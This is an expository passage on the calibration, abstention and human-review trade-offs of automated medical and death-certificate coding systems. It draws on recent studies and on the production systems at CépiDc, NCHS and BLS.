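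Coding studies show that stated confidence can be useful without being a probability. The system in *Hybrid Lexical–Semantic AI Architecture for Automated Cancer Registry Coding* chooses codes for tumors in dogs from a list of candidates and describes its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers tested it on 190 diagnoses with lists of three lengths:

| Candidates on the list | Exact matches at high confidence | Exact matches at medium confidence |
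|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.7% | 37.1% |
| 20 | 93.7% | 47.2% |
| 30 | 95.4% | 72.0% |

At every list length, high confidence was a good sign that a code was correct, but the accuracy of medium-confidence codes nearly doubled as the list grew. The size of this increase is uncertain because only 25 diagnoses had medium confidence with the longest list. The researchers warn against reading the labels as calibrated probabilities.

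The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, human coders agreed with 17 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's least confident codes and 83 percent of its codes with a confidence of at least 0.9. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement barely changed between confidence scores of 0.5 and 0.9 and rose only above 0.9. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so 0.85 was near the top of its range. These figures measure agreement with human coders, who may be wrong, and the codes are for teaching rather than medicine.

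Stated confidence can also be too low. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) had a model work out the order of cancer patients' treatments. Reviewers then checked patients in stages. Estimates based on the model's stated confidence did not put the remaining error below 5 percent until they had checked 84 percent of patients, 21 percentage points more than it took for the actual error to fall below that level.

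No published study appears to have measured the calibration of current frontier models on full ICD or CPT coding. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian. The model chose the right three-character category for 81 percent of them, but the researchers did not report its confidence. They did measure the calibration of their own classifier, though only for the first letter of the code. The classifier's confidence was higher on average when it was right, but did not consistently match its accuracy.

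### Recalibration

If a model's scores rank codes well but don't match how often the codes are right, developers can correct the scores using records with known codes. A common method, isotonic regression, groups predictions by score and replaces each score with the accuracy of its group, without reversing the order of any two scores. If codes with scores near 0.9 are right 70 percent of the time, their new score is 0.7. With few examples, isotonic regression can fit chance patterns, so developers may prefer Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers.

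Ullah and colleagues applied the same correction to every label and often reduced the calibration error to almost zero. Precision did not change because the labels stayed in the same order.

Correcting the confidence scores for each code separately can change how the codes rank. Suppose a model gives N18.30 a score of 0.6 and N18.31 a score of 0.5. If past records show that N18.30 is right 50 percent of the time at 0.6 and N18.31 is right 70 percent of the time at 0.5, N18.31 moves ahead. This should help if both estimates are reliable, but many codes have too few examples to produce reliable ones.

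Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments*, tried separate confidence corrections on notes from a Taipei hospital where doctors choose the codes themselves. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for 73 percent of codes, and its average fell from 0.00083 to 0.00076. But the average F1 per note and the share of right codes among the model's top five fell too.

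Too little data is a likely explanation. The classifier covered 2,588 codes, but the researchers fitted the corrections on only 4,323 notes with about 2.4 codes each. This gave an average of about four examples per code, and more than a thousand codes had none. Isotonic regression would reduce every score to zero for a code with no examples, so the system could never return that code.

The improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) also means less than it seems, because giving every code a probability of zero would have produced an average error of only about 0.0009 to 0.0015, depending on which codes the researchers included. At the strictest setting, the corrected scores were still better at identifying notes whose whole list of codes was right.

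### What breaks calibration

A model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about rare codes. Suppose it assigns 900 common codes and 100 rare ones, all with 90 percent confidence, and 828 of the common codes and 72 of the rare ones are right. Overall, 90 percent of the codes are right, which matches the model's confidence, but only 72 percent of the rare ones are. Kopanichuk and colleagues found that their classifier often assigned diagnoses from rare ICD-10 letters to common ones, and they note that this weakness can persist even as overall accuracy improves.

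When a classifier is used at a new hospital, its ranking of codes can remain useful even if its probabilities become misleading. On reports from Boston, Wang and colleagues' word-frequency classifier did about equally well when it returned its three most likely codes (micro-F1 of 0.46) and when it returned every code above a tuned confidence cutoff (0.44). At a second hospital, using the cutoff gave less than half the micro-F1 of returning the top three codes.

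*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) found an even sharper failure in five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Each model gave a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90 percent of the time. Four of the five met this target on patients from the original dataset, but on a sample of MIMIC-IV patients, all five included the right answer less than 30 percent of the time. The two groups of patients were very different, so this was a severe test.

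A classifier trained on last year's records can be 95 percent confident in a code that the new edition of the code set has deleted. Developers can't immediately recalibrate it, because few, if any, records have been coded under the new edition when it takes effect on October 1. None of these studies measured calibration before and after a change of edition.

Errors in the reference codes can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns the code for high blood pressure to 100 patients with 95 percent confidence, and 95 of them have the condition. If the hospital's coders missed it for 15 of those 95, the model will appear right only 80 percent of the time. Recalibrating it to 80 percent would make its confidence a better estimate of how often the coders record high blood pressure, but a worse estimate of how often patients have it.

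*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that recalibrating a model to match human annotators can worsen its true calibration. If researchers know how often each annotator makes each kind of error, they can correct for those errors. But they can't always work out these rates from the annotations alone, since a code may appear rarely because few patients have the condition or because coders often miss it.

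Medical reference codes contain many of these errors. Schlegel and colleagues compared the codes patients received in the hospital with those they received at an outpatient visit within the next week. Among 493 pairs of codes with the same first three characters, 20 percent differed in the later characters. One patient received E78.2, a specific kind of high blood fat, and then E78.5, the unspecified kind.

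*From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains that the public version of MIMIC-IV leaves out some documents from the chart the hospital's coders used, so many codes have no support in the text that researchers can see. Low confidence in such a code is reasonable for a model that reads only the released text, but it will count as underconfidence.

Errors in training data can affect confidence too. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels used to train a small classifier. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10 percent of the labels corrupted, it was 4.6 points below, and with 40 percent, 24.3 points below. The researchers ran each corruption level only once, and the data used to adjust the confidence scores contained the same errors. ECE barely changed between clean labels (7.0 percent)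 and 10 percent corruption (6.4 percent), although the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident.

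## Do models abstain when they should, and does it help?

A system can avoid errors by abstaining when its confidence score is low, even if the score is imperfect. Researchers call this selective prediction. But the system also withholds some correct codes, which a person then has to assign. The usefulness of abstaining depends on how many correct codes the system withholds for each error it avoids.

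### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a model proposes 100 codes, 16 of them wrong, and the system assigns only those whose confidence reaches a threshold. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = codes assigned ÷ codes proposed

selective risk = wrong codes assigned ÷ codes assigned

Both fall as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Codes assigned | Wrong codes assigned | Right codes withheld | Coverage | Selective risk |
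|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16 | 0 | 100% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 4 | 90% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 75 | 5 | 14 | 75% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 1 | 35 | 50% | 2.0% |

Higher confidence thresholds withhold more correct codes for each error they prevent. Moving from no threshold to 50 percent prevents six errors and withholds four correct codes, while moving from 80 to 95 percent prevents four errors and withholds 21 correct codes.

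Abstaining lowers selective risk only if wrong codes tend to have lower scores than right ones. If this model's scores were random, about 16 percent of the assigned codes would be wrong at every threshold, and abstaining would only create work.

A hospital would probably want to operate near the bottom of the table, where few errors remain. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that researchers rarely test uncertainty scores at such low error rates. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

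### When is a code worth reviewing?

The best threshold depends on how serious errors are and how burdensome reviews are. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when to reject a case if errors and rejections both carry a penalty.

Suppose a wrong code costs a hospital $40 to put right, a review costs $2, and the reviewer always finds the right code. If a proposed code has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs 40 × (1 − p) on average. The system should accept the code when that is less than the cost of a review:

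40 × (1 − p) < 2

1 − p < 0.05

p > 0.95

The general rule is to accept a code when:

p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

For the 100 codes in the table, assigning everything would cost $640 and reviewing everything would cost $200. A 95 percent threshold would cost $140, with $40 for the remaining error and $100 for 50 reviews. If a review cost $10 instead, Chow's rule would set the threshold at 75 percent, and the cheapest option in the table would be 80 percent.

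The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing follows the same logic.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. If the coder gets 10 percent of reviewed codes wrong, a review costs an average of $2 + 0.10 × $40 = $6, and the system should accept any code with confidence above 85 percent. The threshold can also differ between codes. Confusing stage 3a kidney disease with stage 3b may do little harm, while a false record of a stroke could mislead a doctor for years.

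Chow's rule requires a model's confidence to match how often it is right. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, give the standard result that if a model's confidence is calibrated, the answers it gives above a threshold are at least as accurate as the threshold. This guarantee doesn't hold for an overconfident model. If codes with 95 percent confidence are right only 80 percent of the time, accepting one costs $8 on average, four times the price of a review.

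A hospital that can't quantify the harm from errors can set a minimum accuracy and look for the threshold that meets it with the fewest cases left to review. Joren and colleagues state the problem this way.

### One code or a whole record

A system can abstain on a single code or on all of a record's codes, and the difference is large. Suppose a record has twelve codes, each 95 percent likely to be right, and errors are independent. The chance that all twelve are right is:

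0.95¹² = 0.54

For a 95 percent chance that the whole list is right, each code would need to be about 99.6 percent likely to be right.

Errors are not usually independent, since a confusing record can cause several at once. If each record has twelve codes and each code has a 95 percent chance of being right, there are 0.6 errors per record on average. The share of records that are entirely right could then range from 40 percent, if no record has more than one error, to 95 percent, if all the errors fall in the same 5 percent of records. A system therefore can't calculate its confidence in a whole list from its confidence in each code alone.

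Abstaining on whole records sends coders many codes that are already right. If a record has twelve codes and the system abstains unless it is 95 percent confident in all of them, it might send nearly every record to a coder, even when only one code in 20 is wrong. Abstaining on single codes gives the coder a narrower question, but the coder still has to read enough of the record to answer it. The bill may also have to wait, for example when the system accepts E11.22 for diabetic kidney disease but abstains on the code for its stage.

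The question can be even narrower. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a model gives a skin lesion a 62 percent chance of being melanoma, below the 90 percent required for it to answer. An expert confirms two visible features of the lesion, and the model uses that information to complete the diagnosis. A coding system could similarly ask whether the doctor wrote "3a".

Neither kind of abstention can recover a code that the model never considered. Suppose that, for the patient with diabetes and stage 3a kidney disease, a model returns E11.22 and N18.31 with 99 percent confidence in each but overlooks the metformin. Both codes are right, so coverage is 100 percent and selective risk is zero, even though Z79.84, the code for the metformin, is missing. Vals AI found that missed codes were the most common error on whole hospital stays.

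A classifier has an advantage here because it scores every code on its list. If it gives Z79.84 a probability of 40 percent, the system can flag the code even though it falls below the cutoff. A language model that outputs only its chosen codes provides no probabilities for the codes it leaves out, so the system can't flag them in this way.

### Abstaining when a score is low

Deferring uncertain predictions to an expert is a common proposal for making clinical AI safer. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines it for models that assign several conditions at once to intensive care patients, a task with the same structure as coding.

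Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) studied abstention in assigning ICD-10 codes, using data from MIMIC-IV, and also in predicting deaths from hospital notes and classifying outpatient visits.

Abstaining on single codes can lower F1 even as it removes errors. A made-up example shows how. Suppose a classifier decides whether each of 50 codes applies to each of 20 records, which makes 1,000 decisions, and coders assigned 100 codes in total. The table counts only the decisions that remain after each round of rejection:

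| Decisions rejected | Right codes returned | Wrong codes returned | Missed codes | Share of decisions wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30 | 6.0% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 55 | 10 | 15 | 2.8% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 2.5% | 0.50 |

The first 100 rejections remove many errors, but the second 100 remove 45 correct codes and only five wrong ones, because this classifier is usually more confident when it marks a code absent than when it marks one present. It still misses 15 codes because it was confident they were absent and so did not abstain on them. The share of wrong decisions keeps falling, but F1 drops because few correct codes are left. Heavy abstention on individual codes can therefore leave very few codes on the list.

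An older system, DeepTag, abstained on whole records. Nie, Zehnder and colleagues (2018) trained it on 112,558 notes from a veterinary hospital in Colorado. It sorted each note's diagnoses into 42 broad SNOMED CT categories and got the full set right for 48 percent of new notes from the same hospital.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing which notes DeepTag should abstain on. The simpler one used a fixed formula to combine the classifier's confidence in all 42 decisions. The other used a second, small neural network that learned to predict how well DeepTag would do on a note. As they removed more notes, up to 90 percent, accuracy on the remaining notes rose with both methods, but it rose faster with the learned one.

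Nie and colleagues tried several versions of the second network, each using different information from DeepTag, and some did not beat the fixed formula. The approach also depends on new notes resembling the training notes. At a private practice in California, where vets used many abbreviations that the Colorado notes lacked, DeepTag got the full set of codes right for only 17 percent of notes. A second network that learned DeepTag's weaknesses from the Colorado notes might not recognize them in California.

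### How many records could skip review?

The outpatient study from Taipei gives the clearest estimate of what abstention could save on ICD codes. Its notes are short and average 2.3 codes each, and the classifier matched the doctor's full list of codes for 34 percent of the notes. Schlegel and colleagues looked for a rule that would identify those notes in advance.

The system accepted a note only if the classifier gave every returned code a probability above an upper threshold and every other code a probability below a lower one. The lower threshold offers some protection against missed codes. If the classifier gives an unreturned code a 30 percent chance of being right, for example, the note goes to a person.

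Schlegel and colleagues tried every combination of thresholds in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that accepted the most fully correct notes while limiting errors to 5 percent of accepted notes. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.10 on recalibrated scores, the system found half of the notes it had coded perfectly, or 17 percent of all test notes.

That would leave about five notes in six for people to review, but without abstention the system gets two-thirds of its lists wrong. The researchers chose the thresholds to meet the 5 percent limit on one set of notes, so errors could be more common on new notes. They also counted a list as correct when it matched the doctor's, and the same study found many inconsistencies in the doctors' codes.

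The accepted notes probably didn't represent the hospital's work as a whole, because shorter notes with fewer codes tended to be easier and the classifier did much better in some departments than in others. A system has many more chances to fail the test on a discharge summary with 16 codes, so the 17 percent figure probably doesn't apply to hospital stays.

### Models that may decline to answer

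In all of these systems, software applies a rule to the model's scores to determine when to abstain. A simpler approach is to tell a language model that it may abstain and leave the decision to the model.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, tested abstention with multiple-choice medical exams. They removed the right answer from each question and added the option "I abstain", so every other choice was wrong. They also described abstaining as a safety decision with consequences for patients. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answers.

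Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, kept the right answers but made some questions harder to answer. They used questions from two sources, American licensing exams and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, and made four versions of each:

| Version | Key facts | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | No |
| Original with option | Present | Yes |
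| Incomplete | Removed | No |
| Incomplete with option | Removed | Yes |

Adding the option to abstain generally made models less certain of their answers and had a much larger effect than removing the key facts. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and turning on the "thinking" mode of Alibaba's Qwen models made them abstain slightly less often.

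Part of this result follows from the design. A model that has to choose from a list can't abstain unless the list includes an option to abstain. Adding that option also gives the model one more answer to assign probability to, which could make it look less certain even if its assessment of the medical question hasn't changed.

Annotators judged abstaining medically appropriate for 78 percent of a sample of the incomplete questions. They agreed with 71 percent of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained in only 13 percent of the cases where they thought it should.

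Those percentages would fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would have abstained on seven, five of them correctly. If so, the 71 percent is very uncertain, but the low rate of abstention is hard to explain by chance.

### What carries over to coding

Answering an exam question resembles the last step of retrieval, when a model chooses a code from search results. If the search fails, the right code isn't on the list, just as the right answer was missing from Cocchieri and colleagues' questions. In the retrieval tests, most models evaluated on Brazilian primary care, and probably Born and colleagues' models, also tended to choose a code even when no candidate was suitable.

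Questions with missing facts are a less exact match for incomplete records. A doctor who lacks a crucial test result may be right to withhold a diagnosis, but a coder who can't find the stage of a patient's chronic kidney disease should usually assign N18.9, the code for an unspecified stage. A coding model that abstained whenever a detail was missing would send people many records that already have a valid code.

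Exams also ask for one answer per question, so an abstention is visible. A model that lists the codes for a record can silently leave out a doubtful one, so a prompt that lets it skip uncertain codes may replace valid but incorrect codes with missing ones. Abstention is useful here only if the system reports what it left undecided, for example by returning E11.22 with a note that the kidney disease stage is unclear.

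### Training a model to abstain

Since grading usually rewards guessing, developers could change the training instead of the prompt. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) include selective prediction in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They tested the method on trivia, common-sense questions and MedConceptsQA, a set of questions about medical codes. It improved abstention compared with standard methods and kept accuracy high.

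This is closer to coding than a licensing exam is, because a model has to know what codes mean, but it covers only knowledge of the code set. A model could learn to decline when it doesn't recognize a code and still be too confident about whether a patient's record supports one.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a reward based on the area under the curve of selective risk plotted against coverage. This area is smaller when a model makes few errors and is least confident in those it makes. The method achieved a better trade-off between risk and coverage than several other kinds of training, including on tasks unlike those it had trained on. However, the area averages over all levels of coverage, and a hospital that wants a 2 percent error rate needs to know the coverage at that rate.

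When a model abstains, the system can also look up more information and try again. *Rethinking LLM Verification*, by Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, describes a two-stage method that does this for multiple-choice medical questions, using an ontology (a structured vocabulary of medical concepts). In coding, this would mean searching the code set only for the doubtful cases. That would save computing time, but it would not correct wrong codes that the model assigned with enough confidence to skip the search.

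### Conformal prediction

A threshold that worked on past records may not work on new ones. Conformal prediction chooses a threshold for returning a set of candidate codes instead of one. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right code at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past records in which coders have chosen the stage of a patient's kidney disease. For each record, the system calculates:

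score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right code

A high score means that the model thought the right code was unlikely. The system sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and picks one by its position. For a target of 90 percent and n past records, the position is:

0.9 × (n + 1) = 0.9 × 100 = 90

If the result isn't a whole number, the system rounds it up. Say the 90th score is 0.85. For each new patient, the system then keeps every code with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15 percent:

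| Code | Meaning | Model's probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N18.30 | Stage 3, unspecified | 10% | No |
| N18.31 | Stage 3a | 55% | Yes |
| N18.32 | Stage 3b | 30% | Yes |
| N18.4 | Stage 4 | 5% | No |

The guarantee follows from how the scores are ordered. If the new record is the same kind as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct code is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set includes the correct code.

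The argument doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Even a poor model can meet the target, but it needs larger sets. Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by set size and found that larger sets generally went with lower accuracy. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a closed code set provides.

A coder can compare the few codes in the set instead of searching for one. Here the coder only has to check whether the doctor wrote 3a or 3b. A set with one code might need no review, and a set with 30 codes is effectively an abstention.

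### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over all cases, and sets with only one code may be right less often. Suppose the system returns a single code for 600 of 1,000 cases and is right in 510 of them. It returns several codes for each of the other 400, and the right code is among them in 390. Overall, the output includes the right code in 900 of the 1,000 cases, which meets the target. But a hospital that accepted all the single codes automatically would get 15 percent of them wrong.

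The system can also miss most of the rare codes and still reach 90 percent overall if its sets nearly always include the right code for common conditions. Setting a separate threshold for each code would help, but many codes have too few past records for that.

The threshold is reliable only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, the past records used to set it. When they differ, a model can miss its target badly, as the kidney disease models did on MIMIC-IV patients. The annual update of a code set creates a similar problem.

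Finally, the guarantee covers agreement with the reference codes, which the hospital's coders assigned and may have gotten wrong.

### Rejection rates on clinical text

Shrestha and Kim used a version of conformal prediction that accepts or rejects terms a language model has already found in a document. They set a separate confidence threshold for each type of term and flagged any term below it for human review. With a target of 90 percent, the system rejected 9.2 to 11.5 percent of terms from drug labels and 8.9 to 13.4 percent of those from chest X-ray reports.

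The thresholds varied far more. On the X-ray reports, GPT-4.1 needed a threshold between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the type of term. Llama 4 Maverick needed at least 0.90, and more than 0.999 for findings that were definitely absent. A fixed cutoff of 0.95 would have been higher than GPT-4.1 needed but too low for Llama 4 Maverick on definitely absent findings.

The target seems to have largely determined the rejection rates, so their steadiness is less impressive than it looks. For drug labels, Shrestha and Kim report coverage of 88.5 to 90.8 percent. The lowest coverage and the highest rejection rate add up to exactly 100 percent, as do the highest coverage and the lowest rejection rate, so coverage here appears to be just the share of terms the system accepted. A method that aims to accept 90 percent of terms will reject about 10 percent however good the model is.

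The stated guarantee is that the system will keep at least 90 percent of the correct terms. It doesn't limit how many wrong terms the system keeps. Of the findings that GPT-4.1 labeled as uncertain, only 31 percent were correct before the system rejected any. It rejected 13.4 percent, so even if all of those were wrong, only about 35 percent of the accepted findings were correct. A coding system with this guarantee could discard few correct codes and still accept most of the wrong ones.

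### Limiting errors among accepted answers

A hospital that wants to skip human review needs a different guarantee, a limit on the error rate among the answers it accepts. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested how hard this limit is to guarantee. They compared nine ways of estimating confidence in five open models' answers to questions about medical images, such as X-rays and pathology slides.

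Their method tries many thresholds on questions with known answers. For each one, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors in the sample. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this upper limit within the tolerance. If no threshold qualifies, the system accepts nothing.

The upper limit matters because a small sample can look good by luck. If 5 percent of a model's accepted codes are wrong, a sample of 58 still has about a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. A hospital that found no errors in 58 accepted codes would therefore have only weak evidence that the error rate was below 5 percent.

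Most of the results were discouraging. When the researchers set one threshold for all five models and allowed an error rate of up to 20 percent, the best confidence measure let them accept only 11.5 percent of answers on SLAKE, the dataset where the models were most accurate. No shared threshold met a 10 percent error limit on any dataset, and nothing met a 5 percent limit.

Setting a separate threshold for each model worked much better. For each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE, the system could accept about half of the answers at the 20 percent error tolerance. This result is more relevant to hospitals, since a hospital would normally use one model. However, one error in five is far too many for automatic billing.

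Thresholds chosen without the upper limit were unreliable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also chose thresholds that only kept errors below 20 percent in the sample. On new questions, 14 of 36 such thresholds had error rates above 20 percent, compared with one of 20 chosen with the upper limit. A fixed confidence cutoff of 0.8, which needs no labeled examples, failed in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

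Confidence measures that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones did not always allow more answers to be accepted automatically. On one dataset, two measures had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but 2.1 percent of answers could be accepted using the first and 7.1 percent using the second. AUROC reflects the ranking of all the answers, while automatic acceptance depends on the few with the highest confidence scores. A hospital choosing between coding systems would learn more from the error rate among each system's most confident codes than from its AUROC.

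Local examples can improve the confidence measure as well as set the threshold. When the researchers used half of 1,000 labeled SLAKE questions to retrain one measure and the other half to choose its shared threshold, the share of answers that could be accepted rose from 6.8 to 37.6 percent. With fewer examples, using them all to choose the threshold was sometimes better, especially for a single model whose scores were already good.

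The results also depended on what counted as one example, because all five models answered each question and their answers tended to be right or wrong together. Treating each answer as separate evidence raised the share that could be accepted using one measure from 6.0 to 26.9 percent, but the looser threshold then broke the 20 percent limit on new questions.

If a discharge summary is unclear or a model misreads it, several of its codes may be wrong together. A hospital that checks 1,000 codes from 80 records therefore has less evidence than 1,000 independent codes would provide, and should calculate its error limit by record.

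## What happens to the cases a system hands back to people?

When a system abstains, a human coder has to assign the code. This reduces errors only if the coder is more accurate than the system on those cases, which tend to be the hard ones.

Codes above a confidence threshold go straight to the bill or the statistics, and the rest go into a queue for human review. A coder should also check a random sample of the accepted codes, because high-confidence errors never reach the queue. Suppose a system assigns N18.32, the code for stage 3b kidney disease, with 99 percent confidence to a patient at stage 3a. No coder will see the mistake unless the random sample includes that record.

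### Adding up the errors

The total error rate depends on both the machine and the coder:

total error = coverage × machine's error rate on accepted codes + (1 − coverage) × coder's error rate on deferred codes

Take the earlier made-up example of 100 proposed codes, 16 of them wrong. Suppose a coder who handled all 100 would get ten wrong, mostly among the codes the machine is also unsure about:

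| Threshold | Machine assigns | Machine's errors | Coder assigns | Coder's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 80% | 75 | 5 | 25 | 6 | 11 |
| 95% | 50 | 1 | 50 | 8 | 9 |
| Coder does everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

At the 80 percent threshold, the coder gets 24 percent of the deferred codes wrong. A hospital that assumed the coder's usual error rate of 10 percent would expect 7.5 errors in total but get 11.

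At 95 percent, the machine and the coder together make fewer errors than either would alone. On the 50 highest-confidence codes, the machine makes one error and the coder would make two, so having the coder review them would add an error. On the next 25, the machine makes four errors and the coder two, so deferring them to the coder removes two errors. The calculation leaves out missed codes.

### French death certificates

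CépiDc, the French center for cause-of-death statistics, traditionally coded what it could with rule-based software, Iris/Muse, and left the remaining certificates to people. For the deaths of 2018 and 2019, the software could not code 38 percent of the certificates, and there were too few coders to handle them all. *Combining a deep-learning-based approach…* (Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network made up for the shortage of coders.

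The network works like a translation program, reading the doctor's text and writing ICD-10 codes. It was trained on 5.3 million coded certificates. In one example, the certificate lists cardiorespiratory arrest, fluid around the lungs, lung metastases and breast cancer. The network writes a code for each, then repeats the breast cancer code, C50.9, as the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death.

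Coders handled only 3 percent of certificates for those years. They coded deaths of special interest to public health (such as those of mothers and infants), a sample for research, and some certificates on which the network had low confidence. Their share had risen to 15 percent by 2023, according to *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025).

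Both teams estimated how often the combined system gave the same underlying cause as a traditional campaign, in which people code everything the rules can't:

| | 2018–2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coded by rules | 62% | 62% |
| Coded by the neural network | 34% | 21% |
| Coded by people | 3% | 15% |
| Agreement, all certificates | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| Agreement, certificates the rules couldn't code | 84.1% | 91.6% |
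| Network alone, same certificates | 81.9% | 81.7% |

For 2023, the remaining 2 percent of deaths had no certificate. The network's own score barely changed, so almost all of the improvement came from giving coders more certificates.

These figures measure consistency with human coding rather than accuracy. They count every certificate coded by a person or by the rules as correct. If coders were wrong on 10 percent of the 15 percent of certificates they handled, that alone would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

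CépiDc chose many of the certificates for its coders by setting a target precision for each category of death. The calculation is a version of the total error formula that assumes people and rules make no mistakes:

total precision = share already coded + share left to the network × network's precision on that share

If people and rules have already coded 80 percent of a category and the target precision is 97 percent, the remaining 20 percent needs a precision of (0.97 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20, or 85 percent. People code the certificates with the lowest confidence until the category is expected to reach its target.

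Coders' workload rises quickly as the target gets stricter. Boulet and colleagues estimated that coders would have to handle 9,519 certificates to reach 94 percent in every category, and another 24,935 to reach 97 percent. Even then, 11 categories fell short of 97 percent in a simulation of the whole process.

The confidence scores helped find errors. The simulation's results imply that coders disagreed with the network on about 37 percent of the certificates chosen because the network was uncertain about the underlying cause, compared with 18 percent of those chosen at random.

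A system with a good overall score can still make serious errors in small categories. The 2018–2019 system undercounted "other external causes" of death by an estimated 37 percent, and Zambetta and colleagues advise against interpreting trends in that category. For 2023, the estimated undercount was 6.3 percent.

### American death certificates

The United States has about 3 million deaths a year, and NCHS has coded the death certificates with MedCoder since June 2022. According to NCHS's *MedCoder*, the system uses a dictionary and language software to handle spelling and terminology, machine learning to code the common causes, and an older set of rules to pick the underlying cause.

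MedCoder, which codes causes of death from death certificates, handles over 85 percent of deaths automatically according to its entry in the government's list of AI systems, and nearly 90 percent according to CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death*. The previous system handled 70 to 75 percent. That still leaves at least 300,000 certificates a year for people to code. MedCoder sends them the certificates with complex causes or causes it often miscodes.

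HHS describes the automatic codes as accurate but gives no error rate or comparison with human coders. The higher share therefore shows that people have less work, but not whether the codes are better or worse than before.

The cases that reach people can differ greatly from the rest. In 2018, the old system automatically coded 79 percent of all death certificates but only 33 percent of those for drug overdoses, according to NCHS's *Strengthening the Data Infrastructure for Outcomes Research on Mortality* (2023). An overdose death was more than three times as likely as the average death to wait for a human coder, which added days or weeks. A count of only the automatically coded certificates would have badly underestimated overdose deaths during a national epidemic.

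### Workplace injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) codes employers' short descriptions of injuries. Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and broke an arm. The case gets separate codes for the job, the fracture, the arm, the fall and the floor.

BLS accepts a code automatically when the model's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. In 2014, it did this only for occupation codes, and the model assigned 26 percent of them. By 2019, the model was assigning about 85 percent of all codes, according to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

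Two later changes show how coverage can fall when the cases or the codes change. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the automatic share for each type of code:

| Type of code | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 90% | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 94% | 73% | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 91% | 70% | 95% | 82% |
| Source of injury | 71% | 50% | 92% | 84% |
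| Secondary source | 91% | 73% | 94% | 79% |
| Event | 73% | 66% | 93% | 81% |

In 2020, BLS sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people, because the disease was new and the model had no examples to learn from. After BLS added coded cases to the training data, the rate of automatic coding recovered.

In 2023, BLS adopted a new edition of its injury codes, and some of its old training examples did not convert cleanly. The share of codes assigned automatically fell for all five types of injury code but rose for occupations, which use a separate code set. A hospital that updates its model for a new edition of ICD-10-CM should plan for more cases to need human review.

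The evidence on accuracy is older and less detailed. BLS's *Note to Reviewer*, a filing about a planned experiment, describes the computer's codes as at least as accurate as those of trained coders. It cites a 2014 comparison by Measure, who works for BLS. The comparison predates the neural networks BLS now uses. A later BLS paper, *Deep neural networks*, repeats the favorable comparison but adds that the automatic coders "still make plenty of errors".

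### Showing coders a list of suggestions

A review queue can show coders the machine's suggestions or only the record. Suggestions may save time, but coders may accept a plausible wrong code, or see a short list and stop looking for codes it omits.

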